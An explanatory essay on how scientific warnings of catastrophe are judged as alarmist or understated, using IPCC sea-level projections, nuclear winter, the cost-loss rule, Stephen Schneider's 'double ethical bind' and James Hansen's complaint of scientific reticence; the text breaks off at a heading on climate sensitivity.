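# Understatement and alarmism in scientific warnings: climate change and nuclear winter

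## Climate change, nuclear winter and the two ways a warning can fail

Understatement and alarmism are opposite faults that critics find in scientific warnings of catastrophe. Scientists understate a danger when they make it sound smaller, less likely or less certain than the evidence suggests. Critics call a warning alarmist when they think it overstates the danger in the same respects. Climate scientists have faced both complaints. Sceptics have accused them of exaggeration since the late 1980s, often suggesting that they want attention and research money. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), argued instead that scientists lean toward the less alarming estimate. The researchers who warned in 1983 of a "nuclear winter", a severe global cooling caused by soot from burning cities, also faced the charge of exaggeration.

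Scientists can now compare climate projections with several decades of measurements. Nuclear winter remains untested because no nuclear war has taken place, so the argument over it relies on models of fire, smoke and climate.

### The IPCC, the ice sheets and the burning cities

Many disputes about climate warnings concern the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the Environment Programme, set it up in 1988 to give governments regular assessments of climate science. It has 195 members, and hundreds of volunteer authors and thousands of reviewers work on its reports, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024). The panel assesses published research and does none of its own, so it does not run models or measure the weather, according to a second IPCC fact sheet (2024). Its authors judge how much confidence the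 published findings deserve and express that judgement in words with fixed meanings. "Likely", for instance, means a probability of at least 66%. They may describe the effects of different policies, but they do not tell governments which to choose.

The complaint that scientists understate risks is strongest for sea level, because ice sheets are hard to predict. Scientists can calculate reasonably well how much seawater expands as it warms and how fast mountain glaciers melt, but it is much harder to calculate how fast the great ice sheets will flow and break into the sea. Antarctica holds 88% of the world's land ice, according to Carbon Brief's *The challenges in projecting future global sea levels*, and Klose and Winkelmann (2025) call its future one of the main uncertainties in sea-level projections, if not the main one. Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on ground that lies below sea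 level and slopes downward inland. As the edge retreats into deeper water, the ice there is thicker and flows out faster, so the retreat may feed itself. Models disagree widely about the speed. *The Ronne Ice Shelf survived the last interglacial* (2025) reports that most models give a few tens of centimetres of sea-level rise from Antarctica by 2200 even under very high emissions, while one that includes the collapse of tall ice cliffs gives 5 metres. Observations do little to narrow the range, because ice sheets respond slowly to warming. In its latest full assessment, the IPCC put the total rise by 2100 at 44 to 76 centimetres under medium emissions, but said it could not rule out more.

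Burning cities could cool the planet. Nuclear explosions set fire to buildings and fuel, and hot air carries soot from the fires upward. Rain soon washes out the soot that stays in the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years and spread around the globe. The soot absorbs sunlight, so less reaches the ground, temperatures and rainfall drop, and harvests fail far from the war. The most important quantity is the soot injection, the mass of soot that reaches the upper atmosphere, measured in teragrams (1 teragram is 1 million tonnes). The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) stresses that every step in this process is uncertain, from the choice of targets to the response of crops, and that the uncertainties accumulate.

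### A short chronology

- 1978: The glaciologist John Mercer warns in *Nature* that warming from carbon dioxide could destroy much of the West Antarctic ice sheet.
- 1982: Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculate that smoke from a nuclear war would cut midday summer sunlight over much of the Northern Hemisphere at least by half.
- 1983: Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan, known by their initials as TTAPS, publish the nuclear-winter study. In their baseline war, temperatures on the northern continents fall to about −23 °C.
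- 1985: The US National Research Council reviews the question; the modelled cooling is 10 to 20 °C.
- 1988: The climate modeller James Hansen tells a US Senate committee that global warming has begun. The IPCC comes into being.
- 1989: The climatologist Stephen Schneider describes a "double ethical bind" between stating every doubt and being heard.
- 2007: The IPCC projects a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, leaving out any future speeding-up of the ice sheets. Hansen publishes a complaint about "scientific reticence". Separately, Robock and colleagues calculate that 5 teragrams of soot from a regional nuclear war would cool the globe by about 1.25 °C.
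- 2011: Researchers publish RCP8.5, a very high emissions scenario (an assumed path of future greenhouse-gas emissions, for use in climate models).
- 2018: Reisner and colleagues model a similar regional war, find that only about 0.2 teragrams of soot rises above 12 kilometres, and see no significant cooling.
- 2026: The United States announces in January that it will leave the IPCC, as the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026) records. Scenario developers judge RCP8.5 implausible. In December governments agree the IPCC's 2027 budget but put off the timetable of its next assessment until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

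### False alarms and missed warnings

A warning can fail as a false alarm, when the predicted harm does not happen, or as a missed warning, when harm happens without one. Statisticians similarly distinguish Type 1 errors, which are conclusions that an effect is real when it is not, from Type 2 errors, which are failures to detect a real effect. William Anderegg and colleagues, in a study summarised in CIRES's *Errors in Climate Science May Hide Real Risks* (2014), pointed to the overstated melt rate for Himalayan glaciers in the IPCC's 2007 reports as a possible Type 1 error and to the reports' low sea-level range as an example of the opposite danger.

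The two pairs of terms do not match exactly, because a warning can be a false alarm without a Type 1 error in the science behind it. In February 1992 NASA scientists announced that a severe ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. They had measured greatly elevated levels of chlorine monoxide, a compound that destroys ozone when sunlight returns after the polar winter. The late winter was warmer than they expected, so the cloud particles on which the key reactions take place did not form, and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf. Yet as Brysse and colleagues point out, the chemistry was not wrong, and an Arctic hole did form in the very cold winter of 2010–2011.

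Ordinary scientific practice guards mainly against Type 1 errors, or false positives. Researchers usually claim an effect only if chance alone would produce data at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. This limits false positives to one in twenty when no effect exists, but it does not limit how often researchers miss real effects. If a real trend is twice as large as the typical random error in measuring it, a test at the 5% level will detect it only about half the time. The rest of the time, the researcher reports no significant trend, and readers may take this to mean that there is none.

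Scientific custom has the same effect, because whoever makes a new claim carries the burden of proof and established knowledge stands until strong evidence overturns it. Brysse and colleagues think this is probably good overall, since it protects science from fads. Waiting also does little harm when the answer has no practical consequences. But when delay is harmful, the right standard of evidence depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and a fixed 5% threshold doesn't account for that. For this reason, some statisticians want the threshold to vary with the potential harm, according to a passage quoted in Penn State's *Standards of Proof and Handling of Uncertainty*.

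A detector with a low rate of Type 1 errors can still give many false alarms. For example, a danger might be present on one day in a thousand, and a detector might never miss it but go off wrongly on 5% of safe days. Over a thousand days, it would give about 50 false alarms and one true one, so 98% of its alarms would be false. Critics who count failed warnings are measuring the share of alarms that are false, not the share of safe days with a false alarm, which is the Type 1 error rate.

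### The cost-loss rule

How likely must a danger be before protection is worth buying? Meteorologists have a standard answer, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces back to work by Ångström in 1922. Let *C* be the cost of protection, *L* the loss if the event strikes someone unprotected, and *p* the probability of the event. Protection costs *C* whatever happens. Going without it costs *L* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, which makes *pL* on average. Protection is the cheaper choice when *C* is less than *pL*, or in other words when

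*p* > *C*/*L*.

Take *C* = 1 and *L* = 100. The threshold is 1%. Over 100 similar occasions the sums come out as follows.

| Probability of the event each time | Cost of protecting every time | Average loss without protection | Occasions on which nothing happens, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100 | 50 | 99.5 |
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| 2% | 100 | 200 | 98 |
| 10% | 100 | 1,000 | 90 |

The two policies are equally good when the chance of disaster is 1%, and protection is better when the chance is higher. So a 1% chance is enough to justify acting, even though no disaster will follow 99 of every 100 warnings given at that level.

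Thresholds this low occur in everyday business. Richardson lists estimated ratios of *C* to *L* of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel to load on aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who each lose an hour's work at $10 lose $60 in total, and three sheep at $200 each are worth $600, so the boy should call for help whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely. Up to 90% of his calls could then be false alarms without any fault in his judgement, but the villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three.

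At most 90% of the boy's alarms would be false, and the share would be that high only if he put the chance of a wolf at exactly 10% every time he called. In practice he would also call on days when he was nearly sure. If his probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the share of false alarms would be (1 − threshold)/2, or 45%, by Roulston and Smith's formula. For rare catastrophes most of the probabilities are low, so the share is closer to 90%.

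One failed warning does not show that the warner was wrong. A scientist who puts a danger at 1% gives a 99% chance that nothing will happen, and a critic who says there is no danger gives 100%, so when nothing happens, the outcome hardly favours one over the other. Even after a hundred independent warnings, each correctly set at 1%, there is a 37% chance that none has come true. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* makes fun of villagers who miss this and call the boy an alarmist because no wolf came. This defence only works for people who gave a low probability. If someone announced a 95% chance of disaster and nothing happens, that counts heavily against the forecast.

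The rule's assumptions suit road-gritting better than the end of a civilisation. It treats the decision as one of a long series, so the average outcome is what matters. It expresses every consequence as a number and assumes that protection works completely. If protection prevents only half the loss, the threshold doubles, to 2% in the example. The rule also assumes that people keep heeding warnings after many false alarms, which they may not. In climate policy, protection is also expensive, and two people who agree about *p* can still disagree about *C* and *L*.

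The 1983 warning about nuclear winter was that the climate would cool if there were a large nuclear war. There has been no such war, so the absence of a nuclear winter is no evidence against the warning. If a correct warning persuades people to prevent a disaster, it will look like a false alarm afterwards.

### Belief, statement and advice

People who accuse scientists of alarmism or understatement often confuse the probability a scientist believes, the probability the scientist states, and the advice the scientist gives. Only a gap between the first two is a question of candour. In a 2009 interview with Brysse, Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists' own best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those in the IPCC report. That is one scientist's impression, and outsiders can seldom check it because private beliefs leave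 few records. They can check whether a stated probability fits the evidence available at the time, which even a sincere scientist can misjudge.

Advice depends on *C* and *L* as well as *p*, and climate physics supplies neither. A scientist who thinks a collapse of the ice sheet is 2% likely this century may consistently call for urgent action. A critic who infers from this urgency that the scientist is predicting collapse has mistaken advice for a forecast. It is also a mistake to hear "2%" and conclude that the scientist sees no reason to act. Roulston and Smith propose that forecasters publish probabilities and leave the decision to users, since a bare "wolf!" already contains a guess about what the users stand to lose. This is a good remedy for weather services, whose users know their own costs, but a government facing the loss of its coastal cities may reasonably want advice too.

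The kind of document matters as well. A research projection is the result of one study under stated assumptions, such as a particular emissions scenario, and may be deliberately extreme. A consensus assessment is a group's judgement of many such studies. A public statement, such as a press release, an interview or testimony to a legislature, is short, and it is what most people hear. Projections of sea level rise show how much can change between them. The IPCC's 2007 assessment gave a top figure of 0.59 metres, while individual scientists soon published estimates of up to 2 metres by 2100. The IPCC noted that its figure left out future changes in the flow of the ice, but only about 30% of the media reports that Anderegg and colleagues examined mentioned this.

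## Stephen Schneider on being both honest and effective

The climatologist Stephen Schneider, then at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, wrote in 1988 about how caveats get lost between research and the public. This was a year before the magazine interview that made his views famous, and the United States had just been through a summer of heat, drought and fires. His editorial in the journal *Climatic Change*, *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988* (Schneider, 1988), described what happened when reporters, politicians and business groups asked scientists whether the greenhouse effect was to blame.

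By July, news magazines had put the story on their covers, and television stations were illustrating it with ruined crops and dry rivers. Most of the coverage contained very little science. The drought of May and June had a more immediate cause, a displaced jet stream that steered storms into Canada. Schneider's colleague Kevin Trenberth suspected that unusually cold water in the equatorial Pacific had displaced it. Nobody could tell from one bad summer whether the drought was part of a global trend, but viewers heard about the connection so often that they came to believe it.

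Schneider had argued for years that greenhouse gases could change the climate greatly by the middle of the 21st century, so he was pleased that the public was finally paying attention. He also worried that if the summer of 1989 turned out cold and wet, which was quite possible, people might lose interest and scientists would lose some of their credibility. The public would see the warnings as a false alarm, even though one cool summer is weak evidence about a trend that takes decades.

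Schneider called the scientists' position a "double ethical bind". Loyalty to the scientific method obliges them to state their doubts. Most also want to make the world a better place, and Schneider thought this obliged them to be open about their values and to work to promote them. Promoting concern about the climate requires the media. A twenty-second television spot could reach 50 million Americans, but it left no time for caveats. Schneider had no formula for balancing effectiveness against honesty, but he thought scientists who refused to try would be partly to blame if they disliked how others explained their work.

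### The *Discover* passage

In an interview with the writer Jonathan Schell, published in *Discover* magazine in October 1989, Schneider made much the same argument in looser words. Schneider (1996) reprinted the full nine-sentence passage in *APS News*, the newspaper of the American Physical Society.

Schneider begins by saying that scientists are "ethically bound to the scientific method", so they must tell the whole truth, including every doubt and caveat. He then says that scientists are also human beings. Like most people, they want a better world, which for a climate scientist means reducing the risk of disastrous climatic change. He has not yet said how to reconcile these two obligations.

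Schneider says that scientists need broad public support to reduce the risk, and media coverage to win that support. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements", he says, and mention few doubts. Much of the later dispute is about the words "have to". He could be describing the only terms on which the media will give coverage, or he could also be advising scientists to accept those terms.

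Schneider adds that no formula can solve the double ethical bind and that each scientist must decide on "the right balance" between being effective and being honest. He ends, "I hope that means being both," although striking a balance normally means giving up some of one thing to get more of another.

### How the quotation changed

The *Detroit News* printed a shorter version in an editorial attacking Schneider. ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009) compares it with the original. The newspaper left out his promise to tell the whole truth, his wish to reduce the risk of climate change, the sentence about the double ethical bind and his closing hope of being both honest and effective. It kept the words "To do that", which originally referred to reducing the risk of climate change. Without that context, Schneider seems to want publicity for its own sake. When the ClimateSight blogger asked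 him about the shortened version, he called it "a major misquote".

The economist Julian Simon went further and added words to Schneider's quotation. In *Resources and Population*, a March 1996 article for *APS News*, Simon offered to bet that any trend in material human welfare would improve. Near the end he answered a question about whether doomsayers might have helped the environment by warning people. Simon said he did not criticise people whose warnings were wrong unless they were wilfully ignorant or dishonest. But he thought some forecasters knowingly exaggerated, and he gave Schneider as an example, quoting him as saying that scientists "should consider stretching the truth" to gain support. Schneider had never said this. Simon also left out the whole opening about the scientist's duty, the double ethical bind and the final sentence.

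Simon told the editor about the false words after the issue was in print, and *APS News* gave Schneider space to reply. According to Schneider, the two men had argued about the passage in a debate for Australian television in November 1995, so Simon had heard about the missing context months before his article appeared. They had also quarrelled over a bet that Schneider and the biologist Paul Ehrlich offered on 15 environmental trends they expected to worsen. Simon refused it because he did not bet on physical conditions such as the ozone layer.

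Simon withdrew the invented words but kept using shortened versions of the quotation, according to *Google and the quote doctors* (John Q, 2005), a blog post by the economist John Quiggin. In 2005 the sociologist Frank Furedi used a version with exactly the same omissions as the one the politician Dick Taverne used in the *Guardian*. Quiggin guessed that Taverne had found it in *The Economist*, which had taken it from the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg. Lomborg had at least printed the full passage in a footnote.

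In 2014 two lawyers seeking the emails of climate scientists at the University of Arizona submitted a court brief that attributed the words about stretching the truth to Schneider. They cited his 1996 reply, in which he had put Simon's words in square brackets to show that he had not said them, but they removed the brackets and also left out his last sentence. DeSmog's *David Schnare and Jon Riches Mislead Arizona Court* (2016) shows their text beside the earlier versions.

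### Loaded dice and other remedies

Schneider complained in his reply that critics also ignored his solutions. One was to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. His favourite, which he had explained in the 1988 editorial, was a set of "climatic dice" with, say, 120 faces representing the weather a region might have in a given summer. Some faces are warm and some cold, some wet and some dry. Greenhouse gases replace some of the cold faces with warm ones. It takes many rolls to tell whether the dice are loaded.

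Schneider did not say how many faces were of each kind, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a fair die has 40 cool faces, 40 average ones and 40 hot ones, and greenhouse gases turn 20 of the cool faces into hot ones. The chance of a hot summer then rises from one in three to one in two. Someone who starts with a 50% belief that the die is loaded should change that belief after one summer as follows.

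| Summer | Faces on the fair die | Faces on the loaded die | Belief that the die is loaded, after one such summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| Average | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Hot | 40 | 60 | 60% |

A summer like that of 1988 should therefore move an undecided person only from 50% to 60%. Even after 30 summers, 15 of them hot, that person would be only about 85% sure if they counted only whether each summer was hot.

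The odds also bear on Schneider's worry about 1989, because even the loaded die gives a cool summer one year in six. If scientists had explained this in 1988, a cool summer would have been only mild evidence against them and not very embarrassing. Scientists who had simply blamed the drought on the greenhouse effect would have had more to explain. Schneider also saw a reason for urgency, because greenhouse gases build up while people wait for more rolls, and society will have to adapt to a larger change.

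He also wanted scientists to back up their short statements with longer ones, such as opinion pieces, articles and books, where anyone who heard a soundbite could look up the caveats.

Schneider thought that scientists who give a probability should say whether it is objective or subjective and what it is based on. An objective probability comes from counting, as when meteorologists use a long weather record to work out how often a region has a dry July. A subjective probability is an expert's judgement about something that can't be counted this way, such as the climate of 2050. In the magazine interview *Facing the Heat* (Antonucci, 2010), Schneider gave roughly a 10% chance that global warming would have little effect and the same chance of a terrible outcome. These were expert judgements, and he pointed out that the only way to get objective data about 2050 was to wait until then.

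His last remedy was to separate "what can happen" and "what are the odds" from "what to do". The first two are questions for scientists, and the third depends on values. Schneider compared deciding what to do to a family choosing how much insurance to buy. More cover makes the family safer, but they can't spend their whole income on premiums.

He followed this advice in a television discussion shortly before his death in 2010. The climatologist Judith Curry quotes the discussion at length in *Stephen Schneider and the 'Double Ethical Bind' of Climate Change*. Schneider said that he did not take 10% risks with the planet's life-support system, and immediately added that this was a personal view based on his own values. He was less careful when he spoke to Antonucci that year about "hurricanes that will take out parts of Miami and Shanghai", without giving a date or a probability. But a moment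 later he described hurricanes as random events that global warming makes a little stronger.

### Does the full passage excuse leaving doubts out?

Some people find the full quotation damaging too. Several readers of ClimateSight and some of John Q's readers commented that it was hardly better than the shortened one. The best argument came from a forensic scientist who was not a climate sceptic. He wrote that in court he has to point out the limits of his results himself, without waiting for a lawyer to make him admit them, because his living depends on his credibility. By that standard, hoping to be honest is not enough, and scientists who can't speak to a reporter without misleading the public should not speak to the reporter. He would not have objected if Schneider had called the scary scenarios a temptation that scientists must resist.

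Schneider's wording gives this complaint some support. "Balance" suggests that scientists may trade away some honesty, and "I hope" is weaker than "we must". In the 1988 editorial, which he could write at leisure, he also asked scientists to find phrases that do not do "too much damage" to complex scientific knowledge, so he seems to have accepted a little damage. He later told a journalist, Bunting (2003), in *No grey areas in a green's world*, that the middle part of the *Discover* passage was a tongue-in-cheek caricature of dealing with the media. That is hard to accept entirely, because he had made the same point about caveats and coverage seriously in the editorial.

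But the passage makes more sense as a description of two conflicting demands, with the media responsible for the second, than as advice to exaggerate. Schneider says that scientists "must" include all their doubts, and then that they "have to" leave most of them out. He can't have meant both as instructions. One of John Q's commenters pointed out that anyone who takes the second statement as Schneider's own advice must take the first that way too.

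His behaviour also supports this reading. In 1988 he would not blame the summer on the greenhouse effect, though doing so would have helped his cause. He told Bunting that groups like Greenpeace "very often grab the worst case". He had also taken part in the research that scaled down the first estimates of nuclear winter. In his 1996 reply he explicitly rejected the idea that the end justifies the means. So people who use the passage as proof that he favoured exaggeration are wrong about him. The forensic scientist's narrower complaint stands, because Schneider does not say in the passage that honesty comes first.

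Some of Schneider's defenders were willing to give up more honesty than he was. In a comment on John Q's post, an astronomer who models the Sun described a dispute over how much oxygen and neon it contains. He wrote in his papers that either the new, lower figures were wrong or explaining the Sun's interior would require new physics. He would tell a reporter only that the figures were wrong. This goes beyond simplifying, because the reporter would never hear of a possibility that the astronomer thought worth publishing.

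A science journalist argued in the same discussion that the public assumes by default that nothing is wrong, so making a fuss can bring people closer to the truth. But the speaker decides how mistaken the public is, and could use this argument to justify almost any exaggeration. Exaggeration would also move people who were already worried further from the truth.

Curry thinks that the bind arises only when scientists try to influence the public and policy, and that a researcher who tells a reporter about a new finding does not face it. This is partly right, but such a researcher may still get only twenty seconds and will have to leave something out. Lack of time alone is no reason to leave out the reassuring doubts and keep the alarming ones, but a scientist who wants governments to act has such a reason and may do this without noticing.

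### Dice and precaution

The communication scholar Chris Russill raised a different objection. He admired Schneider's work but thought it might not be enough for a precautionary policy, which means acting against a serious danger before it is proven. In the passages that Curry quotes, Russill agrees that the dice metaphor defeats one common argument for delay. An uncertain outcome may be worse than expected as well as better, so uncertainty alone is no reason to wait.

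But a die has a known set of faces, so you can work out the odds by counting them. Climate experts have to judge how the parts of a complicated system affect each other, and they may disagree. Russill suggested that people's views about which uncertainties matter depend partly on how much precaution they already favour. He asked whether sceptics gain an advantage by demanding odds as firm as those of a die, since nobody can provide such odds in advance.

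In the worked example, someone who thinks about climate change in terms of dice will ask whether the dice are loaded, and may need decades of summers to be fairly sure. Under the cost-loss rule, a much lower probability can justify prevention. Schneider did warn about the risk of waiting, but he had to add the warning separately because the dice metaphor leaves out the size of the loss.

Russill had a similar doubt about the idea that extreme weather alerts the public. If people act only after a disaster, they are waiting for damage to prove the danger, which a precautionary policy should avoid. Schneider shared this worry, telling Antonucci he feared it would take a hurricane destroying Miami, or fires in the West, to persuade people. He said he hoped for milder crises sooner.

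Russill also worried that subjective probabilities would give experts more authority over questions that ordinary people now judge for themselves. Schneider would answer that the public still decides what to do. He told Antonucci that the average person was not really competent to judge the odds, but could make a good value judgement once they understood the odds. This division is useful but imperfect, because experts decide which outcomes to estimate and which to describe in detail, and their choices affect what the public thinks it is choosing between. Russill thought Schneider had found a "coping strategy" for difficult circumstances but had not rethought how scientists should communicate when a danger is both urgent and uncertain.

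### What the remedies leave unsolved

Schneider's remedies do remove part of the conflict between honesty and effectiveness, because some of it comes only from a lack of preparation. At an ordinary speaking pace, a person can say about fifty words in twenty seconds. That is enough for a scientist to say that greenhouse gases are loading the dice toward hot summers, that nobody can tell whether they caused this one, and that by the time everyone is certain there will be more warming to deal with. The statement is honest and easy to remember, and it gives a reason to act.

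However, scientists do not control how their words are edited, and a producer can cut the sentence about uncertainty and keep the rest. In the television discussion of 2010, Schneider complained that the media presented climate change as either "end of the world" or "good for you", which he considered the two least likely outcomes. If he said that he was worried about the worst case, the media might report that he was certain of it. His longer writings did not solve this problem, because if a short clip misled 50 million viewers, very few of them would find the correction in a book.

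Sometimes an honest statement will persuade fewer people than a misleading one. A better metaphor may not help then, and the scientist has to know which duty comes first. The climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer gave a firmer answer than Schneider's "I hope" in a lecture in Schneider's memory. According to the notes in *Michael Oppenheimer delivers American Geophysical Union’s first Stephen Schneider Lecture* (2010), he said that scientists should never compromise their integrity. Under this rule, they should choose the most effective honest statement.

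The rule still requires judgement, because every short statement leaves something out. A reasonable test is whether listeners would think differently about the danger if they heard the missing caveat. "The greenhouse effect caused this drought" would have failed the test in 1988, because anyone who learned about the jet stream would have reconsidered. "Hot summers will probably become more common" would have passed, though it leaves out a great deal. How often scientists must choose between a persuasive statement and an honest one depends on whether audiences stop listening when they hear about doubts. Schneider assumed that audiences, or at least the media, often would, and researchers have since run experiments on how audiences respond.

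## James Hansen's charge that scientists are too cautious in public

Schneider worried that scientists would leave out their doubts to win an audience. James Hansen, the NASA climate modeller who told the US Senate in 1988 that global warming had begun, thought many of his colleagues were instead too cautious in public. Hansen (2007), in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, argued that they feared a large rise in sea level but were reluctant to say so publicly before the evidence was conclusive.

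Hansen thought of the phrase while a lawyer for car manufacturers was questioning him in court. The manufacturers were suing the California Air Resources Board, and Hansen had said that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if greenhouse-gas emissions kept growing every year ("business as usual"). He admitted that he was not a glaciologist. The lawyer then asked for glaciologists who publicly agreed with him: "Name one!" Hansen could not think of one on the spot. This dismayed him, because the scientists he talked to and emailed seemed deeply worried about the ice sheets.

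By the time he wrote the article, he could cite one published estimate of about a metre, by Stefan Rahmstorf. But Rahmstorf is an oceanographer, so his name would not have satisfied the lawyer.

### Mercer, the lost grant and the secret ballot

Hansen thought he had seen the same thing happen to John Mercer, the glaciologist who warned in 1978 that the West Antarctic ice sheet could disintegrate. Other scientists called Mercer's paper alarmist, and Hansen noticed that people treated these critics as more authoritative. It was not obvious at the time who was right, but the scientists who preached caution seemed to get more research money. Hansen called this the "John Mercer effect".

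Hansen believed that a paper his group published in *Science* in 1981, on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, had cost him a grant. NASA had paid for the work with a pilot grant of $230,000 a year, and the Department of Energy had promised to continue the funding when it took over the subject. In *Scientific Reticence*, Hansen (2017) recalls that the department's managers broke the promise and cited published criticisms of the paper. One critic had written that temperature records contradicted the paper's prediction of extra warming near the poles, but Hansen's group replied that the Arctic records confirmed it. The paper also correctly predicted that the 1980s would be the warmest decade on record and that warming would stand out from natural variation in the 1990s.

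Another critic of the 1981 paper, S. I. Rasool, suggested that some scientists stressed the worst case to impress the people who control funding, whereas Hansen thought that caution helped scientists get funding. Hansen could at least point to a grant he had lost, but one grant is weak evidence about how agencies treat a whole field, and the managers may have found the criticisms convincing.

Hansen's best evidence came from a 1989 scientific meeting in Amherst, Massachusetts, which the journalist Richard Kerr reported on in *Science* under the headline "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat". One participant told Kerr that in a secret ballot most people there would say greenhouse warming was "probably there". Another was bothered that a scientist was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". A friend from Hansen's home town, who had congratulated him on his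 testimony, read the article and thought the other scientists had proved him wrong. Hansen thought the article at least implied that the dispute was as much about speaking out as about science.

In these remarks, scientists admit to a gap between what they believed and what they said. But "probably there" is weaker than Hansen's statement to Congress that strong man-made warming had begun, so some of his colleagues may have been less sure than he was, as well as less willing to speak.

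Hansen thought scientists keep quiet partly because people give too much weight to whatever comes soonest, an idea he borrowed from research on how people value the future. A scientist who raises a false alarm may look foolish within a few years, but the harm from a missed warning may come decades later. Hansen also thought that journals more readily accept papers that are full of caveats and do not go far beyond earlier work. He considered caveats essential to science but thought this gradual approach unsuitable for warning the public when there was little time to act.

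### What Hansen conceded

Hansen admitted that he could not see how to prove that scientists were being reticent about ice sheets. He called the matter subjective and conceded that this counted in the plaintiff's favor.

He also thought that reticence was fine for the IPCC, and probably necessary, because its reports need the agreement of most of the world's governments and owe part of their authority to their caution. The panel had just left future changes in ice flow out of its sea-level projections. One of its lead authors, the glaciologist Richard Alley, explained that "we dug our heels in" because they did not know enough to give an answer. Hansen objected that the public would take the resulting figures as a forecast of the total rise in sea level. He wanted scientists to state their fears as well as their doubts, and he wanted the US National Academy of Sciences to hear the evidence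 and quickly publish a separate report in plain language, with appropriate caveats.

### Five metres by doubling

Hansen expected ice loss to speed up because melting leads to more melting. Wet ice is darker than snow, so it absorbs more sunlight. Meltwater drains to the base of the ice sheet and helps it slide. Warm seawater thins the floating ice shelves that hold back the glaciers behind them. As an ice sheet shrinks, its surface sinks into warmer air. He also pointed to the world of three million years ago, which was only 2 to 3 °C warmer but had seas roughly 15 to 35 metres higher. The ice-sheet models of the time mostly lacked these fast processes, and their designers had fitted them to past changes that took thousands of years.

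To show what this could mean, Hansen asked readers to suppose that the ice sheets add 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and that the amount doubles every decade until most of the West Antarctic ice sheet has gone. The total after *n* decades is then

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 centimetres.

After nine decades, in 2095, this comes to 511 cm, or about 5 metres. Half of the rise happens in the last decade, and the first five decades together add only 31 cm.

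The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. Hansen's group also considered doubling times of 20 and 40 years in a 2016 paper usually called *Ice Melt*. If the first decade again adds 1 cm, the totals are as follows.

| Doubling time | Total by 2025 | Total by 2055 | Total by 2095 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3 cm | 31 cm | 511 cm |
| 20 years | 2.4 cm | 11 cm | 52 cm |
| 40 years | 2.2 cm | 7 cm | 20 cm |
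| No growth | 2 cm | 5 cm | 9 cm |

Greenland and Antarctica together now lose about 370 billion tonnes of ice a year. About 360 billion tonnes of water raises the ocean by a millimetre, so this loss adds roughly 1 mm a year, or 1 cm a decade. Hansen's illustration gives 2 cm for 2015–25, twice as much. Hansen and Kharecha (2025), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated. Why?*, agree that the rate of melting did not increase over the past decade, though they expect it to rise after the recent jump in global temperature.

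The ice sheets have therefore not followed the ten-year doubling so far. To catch up, they would have to add 4 cm between 2025 and 2035, about four times the present rate. But the measurements can't yet rule out a rise of metres, because the table's four cases differ by only a centimetre in 2025 but by 5 metres in 2095. If ice loss had started doubling in 2025 instead, the total by 2095 would still be 256 cm. Each further decade of delay would roughly halve that total.

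Hansen had included two caveats. He wrote that he could not prove his choice of doubling time but was confident it was better than assuming steady growth, and his illustration applied only to business as usual. The second caveat does not explain the miss so far, because greenhouse gases have kept building up, and in 2017 Hansen wrote that their warming effect had recently begun to grow faster. But if governments cut emissions and the sea rises by much less than 5 metres, that will not count against him.

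However, Hansen also made a firmer claim in the article, calling it "a near certainty" that business as usual would raise the sea by several metres on the timescale of a century. The evidence for feedbacks and for high seas in the past made this a serious possibility, but it didn't show how fast the ice sheets would shrink. If the rate of ice loss doubled every 20 years, the sea would take about 140 years to rise 3 metres. A glaciologist could have shared Hansen's fear and still honestly declined to call such a rise nearly certain.

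### The word "dangerous"

Hansen later complained about journals as well as colleagues. In *Dangerous Scientific Reticence*, Hansen (2016) describes submitting a paper to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) on how fast the world must cut emissions, along with two reviews that gave it the highest rating. An anonymous member of the editorial board asked him to remove "normative" statements, meaning value judgements, and after several exchanges told him that "dangerous" was normative. Hansen and his co-authors withdrew the paper. *PLOS ONE* published it in 2013, with "dangerous" in the title, after the dispute had delayed it by a year.

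He met the same objection when he submitted *Ice Melt* to another journal. The original title called 2 °C of warming "highly dangerous". Hansen offered "dangerous", but the editor insisted on "could be dangerous", and Hansen accepted that to avoid more delay. He complained that anyone could reach that conclusion "with little or no research". He compared the climate to a dark street known for robberies, where a stranger stands holding what looks like a blackjack. People call such a street dangerous without being certain they will be attacked.

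The *PNAS* board member was partly right, because "dangerous" includes a judgement about how much loss people should accept. But governments had already used the word in the 1992 UN climate convention, which aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. "Could be dangerous" contains the same value judgement but expresses less confidence. If the evidence justified more confidence, the editor's change made the title an understatement. A title or abstract that gave the probability of a particular rise in sea level would have been clearer than either version.

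### How sensitive is the climate?

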